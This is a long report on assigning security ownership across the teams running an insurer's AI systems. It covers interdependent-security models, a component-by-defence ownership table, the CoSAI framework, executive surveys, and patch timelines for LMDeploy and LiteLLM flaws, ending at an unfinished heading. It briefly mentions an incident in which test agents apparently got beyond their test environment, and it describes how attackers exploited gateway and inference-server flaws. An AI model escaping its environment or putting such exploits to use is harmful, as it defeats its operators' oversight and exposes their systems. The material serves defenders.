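The largest difference between the models and a real company is that airlines are separate companies, whereas the insurer's five teams have the same employer, who can tell them to patch. In the example above, the insurer could order both teams to reach 87.5%. Varian shows that a similar rule works between independent parties. A court sets a level of due care, and a party pays for the other's loss only if it fell short. Making parties pay for every failure, however careful they were, does not generally work in the minimum case.

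Kunreuther and Heal agree that firms exist partly to solve such problems, but they doubt that decentralised firms always do. They mention two firms that failed even though each had a head office with the authority to give orders. A single trader in Singapore destroyed the bank Barings, and the accounting firm Arthur Andersen went bankrupt largely because of its Houston branch.

In *It's What You Say Not What You Pay*, Brandts and Cooper (2005) tested whether a manager could get a group out of low effort. Four players acted as employees of a firm whose output depended on the lowest effort among them. Without a manager, the groups almost always slid into low effort. They were then given a manager who could raise bonuses and, in some versions, send messages. In a group stuck at zero effort, an employee on the lowest bonus had to be 94% sure that each colleague would also work harder before doing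 so made sense, and even a much higher bonus only lowered this to 71%. Messages worked better than bonuses, and managers were most successful when they plainly asked for high effort, pointed out that everyone would gain and implied that the employees were well paid. The best types of message raised managers' profits by over 30% on average, while higher bonuses cost slightly more than they brought in.

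So a clear instruction can help a lot, even from a manager who cannot see who is shirking. But the manager in the experiment saw the group's lowest effort after every round, because it determined the firm's output. The insurer's management has no similar measure, since an unpatched server works as well as a patched one until someone attacks it. An order to all five teams also does not cover the forgotten demonstration server, which none of them owns. A common employer can correct the teams' incentives fairly easily, but it still has to find out what they have missed.

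### Four controls and one wrong inventory

Suppose an attack on the insurer has to get past patching, privilege reduction, access control and runtime detection, which stop it with probabilities of 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.7 (invented figures). If the controls fail independently, the share of attacks that get through is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.03, or 3%. If the data and platform teams each believe the other is running privilege reduction and access control, neither control runs, and the share rises to 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, or 12%.

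An intruder who keeps trying new routes at these odds is more likely than not to succeed within 23 attempts against four controls, and within only 6 against two. The teams that run patching and detection would notice no change in their own work, because their controls would still stop the same share of attacks.

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if one control's failure doesn't make another's more likely. Controls run by different teams often share a cause of failure. Suppose all four rely on the same inventory of systems, and the inventory omits one system in ten. None of the controls works on an omitted system, so the share of attacks that gets through rises to 0.9 × 0.03 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.127, or almost 13%, which is slightly more than if two controls had no owner.

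Part of that increase comes from each control covering fewer systems. But even if the four original figures were averages over all systems, including the omitted ones, about 11% of attacks would get through instead of 3%. Each team would report the same success rate as before, but the failures would now fall on the same machines. These figures also assume that attacks land at random, whereas an intruder who finds an omitted machine faces no working control there.

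Laszka and colleagues describe the same effect in software markets, where one flaw in a dominant supplier's product can expose many users at once. A flaw in a container image that every team in a company uses could have a similar effect.

### Skill, money and boundaries

Gaps between teams may matter less than they seem to if most breaches happen because companies have too few skilled people and too little money. A small firm with one overworked engineer has no boundaries between teams, and intruders still get in. Lack of skill works like a high cost of effort in Varian's model, and cost affects behaviour. When Shafran halved the price of protection, the share of players who bought it rose by about 26 percentage points.

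The best reply is that American banks spent less on security than European banks and suffered much less fraud. Anderson attributes this to the American banks spending their money more effectively. The comparison is decades old, and the countries differed in more than their liability rules. It is still reasonable evidence that a bigger budget cannot make up for bad incentives, but neither it nor any of the experiments measures what share of breaches comes from boundaries between teams.

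Anderson also describes a hypothetical product with a million bugs. An attacker spends 1,000 hours a year looking for them and finds one, while a defender spends ten million hours. At that rate the defender finds about 10,000 bugs, or 1% of the total (Anderson's text gives 100,000 and 10%), and has probably missed the one the attacker found. A company that outspends its attackers on finding flaws therefore still needs privilege reduction, access control and detection, which other teams often run.

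The effect of funding also depends on which team gets it. In the minimum case from the table, halving the data team's cost of effort raises the chance that the system works from 75% to 87.5%. Halving the application team's cost leaves the chance at 75%, although that team has more to lose and so more reason to ask for the money.

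## Assigning one owner to each defensive step

A company can close many of the gaps between its teams with a table. Each row is a component of its AI systems, each column is one of the five defensive steps, and each cell names one accountable person. Most of the work is finding all the components before filling in the table and checking afterwards that each person can carry out the steps assigned to them.

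### From an inventory to a table

Suppose the insurer runs its own copy of a language model on rented machines to keep customers' letters under its control. It has three systems to protect: an inference server that answers requests from the claims tool, a document store where the tool looks up policies and old letters, and the Kubernetes cluster that runs both.

The insurer first lists its systems and its identities, meaning every account, human or program, that can log in to something. It should start from records kept for other purposes, such as the cloud provider's bill and the cluster's own list of running pods. The bill would include the abandoned demonstration server even if staff had forgotten it. CoSAI also starts with an inventory, in the first week of a 30-day assessment, and counts mapping 100% of a company's AI systems to the framework as a success. But that percentage covers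 only the systems in the inventory, so a company can reach 100% with an incomplete list.

The next task is to split the systems into components. A split is useful where different people change the parts or the parts face different dangers. The inference server divides into the server program, which engineers patch like any other software, and the model files, which they can only replace. The document store divides into a database and the converter that fills it, because only the converter has to open files from strangers. The cluster divides into the control plane and the nodes with their network. Six components and five defensive steps make a table of 30 cells. A finer split would be more accurate, but teams are unlikely to keep a table of 500 cells up to date.

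Service accounts don't need their own rows. The converter's account is treated as part of the converter, so whoever is accountable for reducing the converter's privileges is also accountable for that account's permissions. In the earlier example, nobody clearly held that duty.

Each cell then gets one accountable person, preferably by post, with a deputy for absences. Engineers from several teams may still be responsible for the work. In the insurer's finished table, each entry stands for the head of that team:

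| Component | Patching | Privilege reduction | Access control | Runtime detection | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference server program | Platform | Platform | Platform | Security | Platform |
| Model files | Platform | Platform | Platform | Security | Platform |
| Document database | Data | Data | Application | Security | Data |
| Document converter | Platform | Platform | Data | Security | Data |
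| Control plane | Platform | Platform | Platform | Security | Platform |
| Nodes and network | Infrastructure | Infrastructure | Infrastructure | Security | Infrastructure |

The head of application is accountable for access to the document database because only the application team knows which claims handler is working on which claim. The data team still runs the database, and its engineers configure the access rule. The head of platform is accountable for the converter's privileges because only her administrators can change roles in the cluster.

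She also has 14 of the 30 cells. That is hard to avoid when one team runs a shared cluster, but management may not have noticed it before seeing the table.

### Checking that the owner can act

Each owner listed in the table needs permission to make the change, staff who know how to make it, and a budget that covers their time. If one of these is missing, management has to supply it or assign the step to someone else.

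The insurer's first draft made the head of data accountable for patching the converter. He could test a new version and pause the pipeline, but he couldn't rebuild the container image, which the platform team supplied. The insurer moved accountability to the head of platform, rather than letting the data team build its own image, because her team already rebuilds images for everyone else. She then needed new authority to switch the converter off if the data team didn't test a fix in time. The data team loses working days whenever she does this, so management should agree to that authority before a patch is urgent.

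The head of security is the named owner in every row of the detection column, but she can't detect anything in the document database unless the data team sends her its logs. If her analysts work office hours, nobody reads alerts from 5 p.m. on Friday until 9 a.m. on Monday, which is 64 hours. The intruder at Hugging Face took fewer than 13 hours to get from one worker to several clusters, and was busiest on a Saturday. The insurer therefore has to pay for weekend cover or have its management accept, in writing, that detection works on weekdays only.

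The same applies to the head of platform's 14 cells. If her team is too small to review every permission each month, writing "twice a year" in the table is better than letting everyone assume a monthly review that doesn't happen.

### What passes at each boundary

Wherever adjoining cells have different owners, one team needs something from another. The insurer records what that is, when it is due, and what the waiting team may do if it doesn't arrive. People tend to leave out the last item, but without it a missed deadline has no consequence. The time limits below are invented.

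| From | To | What passes | Time limit | If it doesn't arrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | Infrastructure | Notices of flaws in the rented machines | As the contract sets | Infrastructure checks the provider's public notices each week |
| Platform | Data | A rebuilt converter image to test | Test within two working days | Platform may switch the converter off |
| Data | Platform | A list of the permissions the converter needs | With every release | The release gets no new permissions |
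| Data | Security | The document database's logs | Continuously | Security calls the data team's duty engineer |

Teams should also write down what they assume about one another. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat et al., 2026) covers two 2025 penetration tests of AI agent products and reports that developers had assumed the existing cloud infrastructure was secure enough for agents because it had already hosted other applications. If the developers had sent that assumption in writing to the infrastructure team, somebody there might have corrected it.

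### What the published frameworks can settle

No published framework can fill in the insurer's 30 cells, but several can shorten the work. Microsoft says that when a customer divides tasks with a provider, security responsibilities generally belong to whoever performs the task. It adds that a provider may offer some security controls as settings for the customer to configure. These are easy to overlook because the provider has built them but the customer may still have to turn them on.

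The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Organizational Responsibilities* (2024) is closer to the insurer's problem. It covers data protection, model security and vulnerability management using RACI, a common scheme that records who is responsible for a task, who is accountable, who is consulted and who is informed. Vulnerability management includes keeping an inventory of AI assets, scanning them, prioritising vulnerabilities and tracking repairs, which is most of what the insurer needs for its patching column. The three areas do not include recovery.

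The Alliance has also published an AI Controls Matrix, and NIST has been developing control overlays for AI, which adapt its general catalogue of security controls to particular uses of AI. These catalogues help a company decide what the owner of a cell has to do, but not which manager should be the owner. CoSAI draws a similar distinction between NIST's AI risk framework, which it says defines what to do, and its own work, which defines who does it.

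CoSAI's framework is the most detailed attempt to define who is responsible. It has five layers (business and usage, information, application, platform, and model provider) and eight roles, called personas. The roles are agent platform providers, application developers, data providers, users, governance staff, model providers, model-serving providers, and providers of the underlying platform.

CoSAI illustrates the layers with a customer chatbot that reveals personal data in response to hostile input. The model provider is accountable for the model's susceptibility to such input and for documenting known weaknesses. The platform provider is accountable for keeping customers' processes apart. The application developer is accountable for the checks and access controls that should have stopped the chatbot from accessing the data. The organisation that deployed the chatbot is accountable for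 classifying the data and for having an incident procedure. The parties can then ask which control failed, which is easier to answer than who was at fault.

At the insurer, three of these four parties are the same company. CoSAI's specification for rented infrastructure makes the customer responsible for the operating system, model serving, guardrails and monitoring, and the provider responsible for computing power, storage and networking. The insurer can therefore use the framework to work out most of what it should expect from its cloud contract, but much less about how to divide responsibility among the five teams.

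CoSAI also wants verifiable evidence for every assignment, such as logs, test results or approved policies. The insurer could add this to its table with little effort by linking each cell to the latest proof that somebody did the work. CoSAI leaves it to law, contracts and company policy to determine what happens to an owner who neglects a cell.

### CoSAI's rule against its own tables

CoSAI states its main principle as "exactly one accountable party per activity to prevent overlaps". Its detailed tables follow this principle, marking exactly one party as accountable for each of 17 components, from usage policies to computing infrastructure. But five of the components have nobody marked as responsible, so readers have to guess that the accountable party also does the work.

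The summary matrix, which covers the five layers under four ways of buying AI services, is less consistent with the rule. Of the 20 customer cells, 11 are marked "Shared". Another seven are marked "Customer-owned", which the legend defines as full customer accountability, but the provider cell beside each one is marked "Provider-managed", which means that the provider owns and operates the layer. Taken literally, these labels make both parties owners of the same layer. CoSAI probably means that the provider manages whatever lies beneath the customer's part, but a contract that copied the matrix would still be ambiguous.

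The shared cells can reasonably be defended, because a layer contains many activities, and two parties can share the layer while each activity has one owner. The legend supports this reading, since "Shared" there means defined, complementary obligations. On this view, the matrix is a rough guide, and the component tables make the actual assignments.

The defence doesn't cover everything. In its list of evidence, CoSAI names two accountable parties for three of the five layers. More seriously, it gives the application developer and the agent platform's provider "shared accountability" for a single activity, the behaviour of highly autonomous agents, which can do the most damage before anyone intervenes.

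The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI, 2026) also used imprecise wording when it announced the framework, promising "exactly one responsible party" for each component. Taken literally, that would be a different and much worse rule. Patching the insurer's converter requires platform engineers to rebuild the image and data engineers to test it, and a rule allowing only one responsible party would exclude one of those groups.

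Having one accountable party is still a good rule for the insurer, because a second accountable person gives the first a reason to wait, which is how the converter went unpatched. A single owner may be ill, mistaken or overloaded, which is the usual objection to the rule. A deputy can cover for illness, and other teams can still monitor the same component, but their monitoring doesn't relieve the owner of the job.

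### Why layers do not match teams

CoSAI argues that the dependencies between layers stay the same however a company organises itself. This is probably true, and it is why the layers can't show which team should do what. The platform layer alone involves three of the eight roles. At the insurer, it includes the platform team's inference server and the infrastructure team's nodes, so making "the platform layer" accountable for patching would leave two managers each expecting the other to do it.

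The data team has the opposite problem, because its work falls into two layers. CoSAI puts the governance of training data in the model provider layer and the documents that an application retrieves in the information layer. The insurer's data team handles both, often with the same programs. CoSAI's template for a governance committee suggests a lead for each layer: compliance or legal staff for business, operations or security for information, development for applications, platform or infrastructure staff for the platform, and vendor management for model providers. It doesn't suggest the data team as the lead for any layer, although the intruder got in through that team's converter.

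Runtime detection doesn't belong to a single layer either, since an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face leaves traces in several. The table uses defensive steps as its columns mainly because a table organized by layer would have no natural place for a task that runs through every layer.

AI agents make the mismatch worse. In SiliconANGLE's *Beyond shared responsibility* (2026), the analysts Dave Vellante and Krista Case argue that cloud computing divided responsibility by infrastructure layer, but agents spread authority along a chain of models, platforms, partners and customers. They want a responsibility model that sets out what each party may do, who can stop an action, who can show afterwards what happened, and who must cover any loss.

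CoSAI partly addresses this. It grades agents from level 0, for those that only provide information, to level 5, for those that make decisions across several domains by themselves, and it moves accountability from users towards developers and platform providers as autonomy rises. A simpler precaution for the insurer is to give every agent its own row. If the insurer later lets an agent settle small claims, that agent will have an identity, permissions and a history of actions, so each of the five columns will apply to it much as it does to the converter.

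### Who owns AI security now

Few companies seem to have done this. The best figures on executives come from a 2026 survey by IANS, which sells security research, and Artico Search, which recruits executives. *About One In Six Companies Say No Executive Owns AI Governance* (Hinton, 2026) reports that 514 chief information security officers (CISOs) answered the survey's questions on AI. Between 15% and 19% of them, depending on company size, said no single executive was accountable for AI governance.

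Where someone was accountable, their role varied with company size. At companies with revenue under $1 billion, it was most often the CISO, at 26%. At those with revenue between $1 billion and $10 billion, it was most often the chief information officer, at 38%, compared with 11% for the CISO. At the largest companies, it was most often a chief AI officer or head of AI, at 22%, followed by the chief information officer at 18% and the CISO at 7%. Only 73 CISOs from the largest companies responded, so the gap between first and second place is about three people.

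In the same group, 65% had appointed a head of AI security, though most of these people took on the role in addition to another leadership job. A recruitment firm has an interest in new executive posts, and creating a post doesn't define its responsibilities. AI governance is also broader than security, so a company with a clear owner for it may still have no owner for patching its inference server. The survey didn't cover tasks that specific.

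*AI-First Businesses are Paying an "AI Speed Tax"* (Fastly, 2026) announced the results of a survey that dealt more directly with incidents. Fastly runs a cloud platform and sells security services on it. *CISO Accountability Needs an Operating Model, Not a Liability Shield* (Erwin, 2026) gives the main figures. The CISO is ultimately accountable when a breach occurs at 73% of organisations, but IT operations help to manage incidents at 69% and cybersecurity teams at 64%. When asked about ownership, 43% of respondents called it clear and 43% called it unclear.

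Erwin writes "accountable", but Fastly's own summary of the same 73% uses "responsible". The two words describe different duties, and it is unclear which one the respondents meant.

The survey also compares "AI-first" businesses, which build AI into their main processes from the outset, with the rest. Half of the AI-first group lacked clear accountability structures, against 23% of the others. The AI-first group also took longer to recover from incidents, at 6.8 months against 3.9. This may be because their incidents were harder, rather than because ownership was unclear, since 44% of them said attackers had directly exploited AI in their latest incident, against 6% of the others. The survey found that 62% believe shared responsibility speeds up the response, but this is an opinion, not a measurement of response times.

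Survey results differ even more on whom people blame. In *Who gets blamed when AI goes wrong?*, Gaetano (2026) found that people blamed the chief technology officer in some studies and the vendor or the board in others.

In *My Favorite Findings From the AI Security Decisions Report*, Zeltser (2026) reports that over 300 security professionals described how their organisations secure AI. They relied most often on general-purpose security tools and processes they already had, and least often on products made specifically for AI. This makes the ownership table easier to fill in, because most of the tools already have an owner. But the owner of a scanner may not know that anyone expects it to cover the inference server too.

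### What 272 experts said about responsibility

The largest recent study of expert opinion on the subject, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), deals with whole organisations. The researchers surveyed 272 specialists from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their answers. The experts rated how responsible seven kinds of actor are for 24 risks, including security vulnerabilities in AI systems, on a scale from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible). They rated only the risks they knew about, and 103 claimed expertise in AI security.

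Across nearly all the risks, the developers of general-purpose models and the bodies that govern AI, such as regulators, received median ratings of 4 or 5. The public received 2 or 3 on most of them, despite being among the most vulnerable. The experts seem to have mostly agreed on this pattern for AI security too, because one of them objected to "the consensus view that Model Developers are primarily responsible" for such vulnerabilities. The expert argued that the weakness is in the system around the model, that no system can be expected to secure itself, and that whoever deploys the model has to manage its security. A developer that offers its model as a service would also count as a deployer.

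The dissenter is mostly right about companies that run their own models. The developer of the insurer's model can document the model's weaknesses but can't patch the insurer's inference server or narrow the converter's permissions. The Hugging Face intrusion partly supports both views. OpenAI was best placed to keep its agents inside the test environment, but only Hugging Face could have corrected the storage driver's role.

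The majority may also have been answering a broader question. Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility as a combination of obligation, capability and causal influence, and acknowledge that they didn't measure the three separately. A developer could score highly because its choices affect millions of users, even if it can do nothing about one company's cluster. Saeri and colleagues describe disagreement about responsibility as largely normative, so more data wouldn't necessarily resolve it. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, but had no influence on the analysis.

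This study would treat all five of the insurer's teams as a single actor, the deployer, so it doesn't help in choosing between them. It does describe a danger that applies equally inside a company. Spreading responsibility over many actors can add a layer of defence, or it can create an "accountability sink", where everyone has a share and nobody acts.

### Blame without authority

A CISO can be accountable for a breach they had no means of preventing. TechTarget's *Unclear AI risk ownership could leave CISOs in familiar scapegoat role* (2026) reports experts' view that a CISO's authority has to match their accountability. Erwin, Fastly's CISO, says that one team usually owns the vulnerability, another owns the affected infrastructure and a third owns the immediate response. In some attacks, such as a flood of traffic meant to knock a site offline, engineers outside the security team do most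 of the defensive work.

The surveys fit this complaint, though they used different samples. At the largest companies, only 7% of CISOs have primary accountability for AI governance, while in Fastly's survey nearly three quarters of organisations expect the CISO to answer for a breach. The complaint probably applies less to small firms, where the CISO more often governs AI and may well also run some of the systems.

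The argument for holding one executive accountable is that otherwise nobody looks at the whole. Alspach (2026) interviewed Ryan Whelan of the consultancy Accenture for *Every Company Now Needs An AI Risk Officer*. Whelan wants every company to have an executive who examines the risks of new AI systems daily and regularly reports on them to the board. Accenture sells advice on such matters, but his point is sound, because each of the insurer's other managers sees only one part of the table and would not notice a missing row. Whelan also says the executive must be "fully empowered", a condition that companies could easily forget.

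Accountability without that power can make security worse. In Fastly's survey, 94% of organisations had changed their policies in response to CISOs' growing accountability. Some changes, such as clearer roles and more board involvement, were useful. But 45% offered security staff more legal support and 42% promised closer scrutiny of security disclosures. As Erwin points out, legal support doesn't patch systems. A CISO who expects to be blamed for any known flaw may also have a reason not to look for more.

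The ownership table can resolve most of this dispute. The insurer can make its CISO accountable for the six detection cells, for the completeness of the table, and for telling management when an owner isn't doing the work. The other heads remain accountable for their own cells. Erwin suggests that after an incident a board should ask whether the CISO had the means to deal with a known risk and, if the company put off the work, who accepted that risk. The company can answer the second question only if someone recorded the decision at the time.

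Suppose the head of platform wants to stop the converter for a day to install a fix, and the head of data objects because the quarter is about to end. An executive above them both decides to wait two weeks and signs a note giving the reason and the date when permission to wait expires. If an intruder gets in during those two weeks, the executive is accountable for the delay, and the CISO is accountable for whether anyone noticed the intruder.

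The CISO could instead have the power to shut down any unpatched system. That would fully match the CISO's authority to their accountability, but it would recreate the original problem in reverse, since the CISO would be little affected by a halted pipeline and would have reason to be too cautious. For routine patches, the right to take a dispute to a senior executive within a day is probably enough. During an active intrusion, a day is too long, so somebody on duty needs the authority to disconnect systems without asking first.

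## Patching: from a published flaw to a fixed system

The insurer's head of platform is accountable for patching the inference server, but she can't act on a flaw until somebody tells her about it. Each task after that, from finding every copy of the software to confirming the fix, may take only a few hours, but the waits between tasks can last days.

### One flaw in an inference server

LMDeploy is an open-source inference server for models that read images as well as text. In April 2026 its developers disclosed a flaw in the part that fetches images. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026) explains that anyone who could send the server a request could make it contact addresses inside its owner's private network, including the cloud metadata service. Version 0.12.3 fixed the flaw. Suppose the insurer uses LMDeploy to read customers' photographs of damaged cars and has not yet drawn up its table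 of owners.

LMDeploy's developers posted a notice of the flaw on 18 April on the project's page on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code. GitHub added it to its central database three days later. Security teams usually rely on tools that read central databases, so the early notice reaches a company only if someone there follows the project. That person is most likely a platform engineer who works with the software and doesn't think of security warnings as part of the job.

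The next task is to find the affected copies. A scanner normally does this by comparing version numbers, but Yang and colleagues point out that AI projects often number their versions irregularly. Some use build numbers such as b7824, and others use a "latest" label that moves from one version to the next. As a result, scanners miss vulnerable copies and flag safe ones. A clean scan from the security team is weak evidence that the insurer is safe, so a platform engineer also has to check the container images.

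No single team at the insurer can judge how urgent a fix is. In June 2026 CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, ordered federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and put off the rest. The order uses four criteria: whether attackers already exploit the flaw, whether they could automate the attack, how much control it would give them, and whether the system faces the public. CyberScoop reports that agencies must fix a flaw that meets all four within three days and check whether anyone has already used it against them. Agencies have until 7 December 2026 to start meeting these time limits. The insurer can use the same criteria, but its security team knows only about the attackers, and its platform team knows which networks can reach the server. Only the application team knows whether the claims tool passes on customer-supplied image addresses, which would expose a server that seems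 internal to strangers.

Testing also needs two teams. Platform engineers can check that the new version of the server runs, but the application team has to check the model's answers, because the new version may change them slightly. Engineers then install it during a change window, an agreed period when they may alter running systems. Finally, somebody other than the installer should confirm that every running copy has the new version, because containers started from the old image keep running it even after a corrected image is in the store.

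The hours in this table are invented.

| Task | Team that usually does it | Hours | What holds it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the notice and judge urgency | Security | 2 | Other teams have the facts about exposure |
| Find the affected copies | Platform | 4 | Irregular version numbers, unlisted servers |
| Find who may change each copy | Security | 24 | No record of owners |
| Test the new version | Platform and application | 10 | No agreed limit on how far answers may change |
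| Wait for a change window | Platform and application | 48 | Nobody has authority to interrupt the claims tool |
| Install | Platform | 4 | Copies that other teams started |
| Confirm | Security | 4 | Old containers still running |

The process takes 96 hours, and for 72 of them nobody is working on the fix. With the ownership table from the previous section, finding the owner would take minutes. Agreeing in advance on how to handle emergency changes could remove most of the remaining wait.

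Field studies of patching suggest this pattern is realistic. For *A Grounded Theory of the Role of Coordination in Software Security Patch Management* (2021), Dissanayake and colleagues observed 51 patch meetings over nine months at two healthcare organisations. They traced the need for coordination to dependencies between pieces of software and hardware and between different people's decisions. One server's patch may have to wait for another's, and an engineer ready to install a patch may have to wait for a manager's approval.

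A later study by Dissanayake and colleagues, *Why, How and Where of Delays in Software Security Patch Management* (2022), analysed 132 delayed patching tasks from a four-year period and meetings of eight teams from two healthcare organisations. Coordination was the most prominent cause of delay. Most delays occurred during deployment, after the organisation had already obtained the patch, so better scanning would have done little to prevent them.

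The study started from tasks that were already late, so it can't show how often patches are late. Hospitals also have stronger reasons than most companies to keep their systems running, so they probably have fewer change windows. A company that runs an internal claims tool may find it easier to deploy patches but harder to find owners.

### The first attacks on LMDeploy and LiteLLM

Sysdig, which sells security software, set up a decoy LMDeploy server soon after the notice appeared in GitHub's central database. The first attack came 12 hours and 31 minutes after the notice, when the insurer's security team would still have been asking who owned its own server. In eight minutes, the attacker tried to reach the metadata service and searched for databases on the same machine. Sysdig knew of no public attack code at the time. It argues that the notice was detailed enough for an attacker to work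 from, perhaps with a language model's help.

A flaw disclosed the same month in LiteLLM, a widely used AI gateway, let strangers read the gateway's database without logging in. The first attempt to exploit it came 36 hours and 7 minutes after the central notice, according to Clark (2026), Sysdig's director of threat research, in *CVE-2026-42208*. The attacker went straight to the parts of the database that hold keys and settings, but Clark saw no sign that the attacker obtained or used a key.

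In both cases the developers had published their own notice days earlier. The next table compares the attacks with the 96-hour process and with a 24-hour version that leaves out its two waits.

| Notice that starts the process | Hours until first observed attempt | 96-hour process finishes | 24-hour process finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMDeploy, project's own page | 84 | 12 hours late | 60 hours early |
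| LMDeploy, central database | 12.5 | 83 hours late | 11 hours late |
| LiteLLM, project's own page | 127 | 31 hours early | 103 hours early |
| LiteLLM, central database | 36 | 60 hours late | 12 hours early |

Learning of a flaw early mattered about as much as patching it quickly. A company that followed LiteLLM's own page could have taken the full 96 hours and still patched in time. One that relied on the central database would have patched LMDeploy too late, even without the two waits. But these are only the attacks that one company saw. Earlier attacks may have happened elsewhere, and any particular server might go weeks without being attacked.

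Official lists are slower still. The US National Vulnerability Database's entry for the LiteLLM flaw, *CVE-2026-42208 Detail*, is dated 8 May, 12 days after the first attempt that Clark recorded. CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities the same day and gave federal agencies until 11 May to deal with it.

Installing an update promptly can fix a flaw before NVD lists it. A second LiteLLM flaw let any user with a valid key run commands on the gateway's machine. The Hacker News (2026) reports that version 1.83.7 restricted the vulnerable functions to administrators. That version also fixed the database flaw, so a company that installed it in April had fixed both flaws before NVD's *CVE-2026-42271* (2026) appeared on 8 May. According to CIRCL's *CVE-2026-42271 (GCVE-0-2026-42271)*, CISA added the second flaw to its catalogue on 8 June and warned that different products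 may contain the affected component. A company could therefore be running that component without having chosen LiteLLM.

Microsoft (2026) investigated a break-in at a LiteLLM gateway and thinks the intruder probably combined this second flaw with one in a web library. The intruder took the keys to outside model providers and used a stolen database password to copy the keys that the gateway had issued to its own users. They also installed software to mine cryptocurrency and added a login for later use. Updating the gateway afterwards would have closed the original way in, but the stolen keys and the new login would still have worked. Clark therefore advises companies to replace every key held by a vulnerable gateway that was reachable from the internet, even if they find no sign of theft.

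### How typical those attacks are

Most flaws never lead to an attack, and many that do were published long before. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) counted 495 flaws for which evidence of exploitation first appeared in the first half of 2026, including 28 in AI systems. The 495 flaws equal about 1.4% of the number published in the same period. The median time from publication to exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026.

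The time to exploitation varies widely around the median. For 23% of the 495, exploitation began on or before the day of publication. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) reports that it began within the first month for another 15%. For the remaining 61% it began later, and for nearly half of those it began more than a year after publication.

Google's figures look much more alarming. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that the mean time to exploitation was 63 days in 2018, −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025. A negative figure means exploitation began, on average, before a patch was available. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), which covers investigations by Google's incident-response firm Mandiant, reports that exploits were the most common way in, at 32% of intrusions.

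The two sets of figures are compatible. A few flaws that attackers used in secret for months can pull a mean below zero while barely changing the median. Google also counts from the release of a patch, whereas VulnCheck counts from publication of the flaw and includes old flaws that attackers have only recently started to exploit.

In about a quarter of VulnCheck's cases, no patching process could have been fast enough, so the other defensive steps had to stop the attack. In about three fifths, even the 96-hour process would have finished weeks ahead of the attackers if somebody had completed it, but companies often don't finish patching. Tenable, which sells vulnerability scanners, cites Verizon's annual breach report as showing that organisations fully fixed a smaller share of vulnerabilities in 2025 than the 38% they fixed the year before.

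VulnCheck's numbers suggest that not every flaw is an emergency, and Garrity considers the fear of AI-assisted attacks overblown on the evidence so far. The LMDeploy and LiteLLM flaws are still urgent, because attackers could exploit both over a network without logging in, and both programs sit close to valuable credentials. The insurer's 96-hour process may be fast enough for most of its software but much too slow for its gateway.

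### What other teams can do in the meantime

The infrastructure team can usually block outside access to a server in minutes, without waiting for anyone to test the patch. For LMDeploy, Sysdig suggests removing image addresses from requests before the requests reach the server, or switching off image-reading. It also recommends letting inference servers contact only the storage that holds their models and the systems that collect their logs. Clark proposes moving LiteLLM to an internal network, or filtering out requests with suspicious text where a credential should be.

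Infrastructure engineers can restrict the server's connections, but only the application team can say whether claims handlers can manage without photographs for two days. If the two teams agree on this before an emergency, the insurer can close the route soon after the security team judges the flaw urgent, at about hour 2 of the process, which makes the other 94 hours much less risky.

A network block also works on a server without a known owner. The infrastructure team may find the forgotten demonstration server in its connection records and cut it off from the internet while the search for its owner continues. Anyone who still depends on the server will probably complain, which will show who owns it. This method is too crude for a system that might be handling urgent claims.

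Temporary measures have weaknesses. A filter may miss a variation of the attack, and a block at the edge of the network does not stop an intruder who is already inside. These measures also relieve the pressure to install the patch. The insurer should therefore set an end date for each measure and name the person who will check that the patch is in place before removing the measure.

Having more time before patching is useful partly because installing updates immediately is also dangerous. In March 2026 attackers published a malicious release of LiteLLM, and a company that automatically installed every new version would have installed it.

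### Pinned versions and long training runs

Researchers often pin their software, which means fixing the exact version of each library so that they can repeat an experiment. An update to a numerical library can change the results. When a successful experiment goes into service in the same container image, the pins go with it. By then, the researcher who knows why a library is pinned has moved on to the next project, and the platform engineer who finds the pin can't tell whether removing it would break the model.

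The insurer could require every pinned library version in a system that serves customers to have a named owner, a reason and an expiry date. When the date arrives, the platform team either updates the library or asks the owner to justify keeping the old version for another few months. Experiments can keep their old versions on machines that hold no customer data and have no network route to machines that do.

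A training run presents a harder choice, because it may occupy thousands of graphics processors (GPUs) for weeks. The research team doesn't want to stop it for a patch, and the platform team may not have the authority to insist. But a stopped run can resume from a checkpoint, a copy of the model's state that training software saves regularly.

Large training runs already stop often. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions during a 54-day period of training Meta's largest Llama 3 model, or between eight and nine a day. Of these, 47 were planned, for reasons such as firmware upgrades. Meta had automated much of the recovery, so a smaller laboratory would lose more time at each stop, but the figures still weaken the claim that a run can't be interrupted at all.

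Engineers can apply some patches one node at a time, while a spare does the work of the node being patched. A library that all the nodes use to communicate may need to change everywhere at once, which requires a full stop. The research and platform teams could agree that urgent patches go in at the next checkpoint and that others wait for the end of the run. Somebody still has to be accountable for calling the stop, because at any given moment it will seem less disruptive to continue.

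### Drivers and firmware

A GPU depends on a driver, which lets the operating system use it, and on firmware, the software stored on the device. Neither naturally belongs to a software team. All containers on a node use its driver, so an application team can rebuild its image with every available patch and still run on a vulnerable driver. Scans of installed packages often miss firmware.

The driver also has to be compatible with the computing libraries inside the containers. Updating the driver can break the platform team's inference servers, and the infrastructure engineer usually has to move all work off the node and restart it. The platform team gets the complaints if a model stops working, so it has a reason to ask for a delay. On rented machines, the cloud provider normally maintains the firmware, while the customer may have to maintain the driver, depending on the service.

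In the insurer's ownership table, the head of infrastructure is accountable for patching "nodes and network", which his engineers could easily take to mean only the operating system. A separate row for drivers and firmware would prevent that misreading. He would be accountable for that row, platform engineers would be responsible for testing new drivers against their images, and the cloud contract would specify which firmware the provider updates.

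### ShadowMQ: one flaw in several frameworks

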